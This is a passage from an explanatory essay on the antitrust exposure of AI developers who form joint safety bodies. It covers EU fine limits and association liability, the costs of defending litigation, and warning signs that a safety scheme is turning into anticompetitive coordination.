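Because the limit depends on turnover, a developer that makes no profit can still owe billions. The Commission reduces a fine for inability to pay only in exceptional circumstances. If Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, had decisive influence over it, the Commission could base the limit on Alphabet's turnover of more than $350 billion a year. The Commission may reduce a fine if public authorities encouraged the conduct. It may also give full immunity to the first member that supplies enough evidence for a case, so a developer angry about losing a vote would have a strong reason to report the others.

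If the developers set up a safety body as an association, the Commission could fine the body itself. If the infringement concerned its members' activities, the limit would be 10% of the combined turnover of the members active in the affected market, or $16 billion for four developers the size of the one above. If the body could not pay, it would have to ask its members for the money. If they did not provide it, the Commission could collect from any company with a representative on the panel that made the decision, and then from other members active in the market. A developer that kept its employees off the panel would therefore not be among the first to pay.

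The Commission can also order the companies to end an infringement and fine them up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day they disobey, or about $5.5 million a day for the developer in the example. The EU does not treble damages for customers. A company that pays more than its share of those damages can recover the excess from the other companies.

### The cost of winning

A lawful scheme can also be expensive to defend. Suppose each developer would spend $30 million on lawyers, economists and document searches to defend the scheme through trial, and has a 90% chance of winning. The four would spend $120 million, while the expected award in the subscribers' case is $18 million (10% of $180 million). Winning defendants normally cannot recover their legal fees from the plaintiff, although a winning plaintiff recovers its fees from them.

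Felstead argues that a company's general counsel will ask whether a pause is worth years of litigation and possible class actions, and that this discourages cooperation even if a court would eventually approve it. The companies would also pay for the lawsuit, while much of the benefit of preventing an attack would go to other people.

In *Texas Industries* the U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged that severe penalties could discourage legitimate agreements. One expert quoted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce agrees that legal fears may prevent useful cooperation, but sees little reason to "clutter the law with bespoke exceptions". That view is easier to accept for the panel that only publishes its findings, because if its members have not promised to withhold models, a judge may dismiss a complaint before the costly search through their emails begins. Members of the binding panel are more likely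 to pay for a full defense, because they have made a written promise that a plaintiff can challenge. Developers under the public threshold would have the least to defend.

### Signs that a scheme is failing

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* advises companies to define their cooperation narrowly, limit exchanges of sensitive information, keep their decisions independent and consider whom they might exclude. A scheme that begins this way can change without anyone rewriting its rules. Members should watch for these signs:

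- Rivals see unreleased product plans. Evaluators need the model and its technical details, but competitors do not need its price or launch date. If a developer's sales team knows when a rival's model is due because of the safety body, the members can no longer say that they exchange only what safety requires.
- Exceptions favor founders. Suppose the panel waives the threshold for four of the founders' five models but for none of the five from outsiders. Each decision may have a good explanation, but a plaintiff would show the jury the totals.
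- The threshold follows one developer's schedule. It might rise shortly before that company's launch or fall before a competitor's. The body should record who proposed each change and which models that company was testing at the time.
- Pauses have no end date, or the panel renews them without new evidence. In the subscribers' example, each extra month adds $30 million to the trebled damages.
- Limits spread from release to training. Holland & Knight note that Amodei suggested coordination on the amount of computing power used in training. Such a limit holds back everything a model can do, so developers would struggle to justify it as a response to hacking.

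A member that sees these signs should object in writing and, if nothing changes, leave openly. In the United States, a company that clearly tells the other members it is withdrawing can generally avoid liability for what they do afterwards, but not for what it has already done. In the EU, a member can avoid contributing to an association's fine if it never carried out the unlawful decision and actively distanced itself before the investigation began, so a developer that has already delayed a model under the scheme would not qualify.
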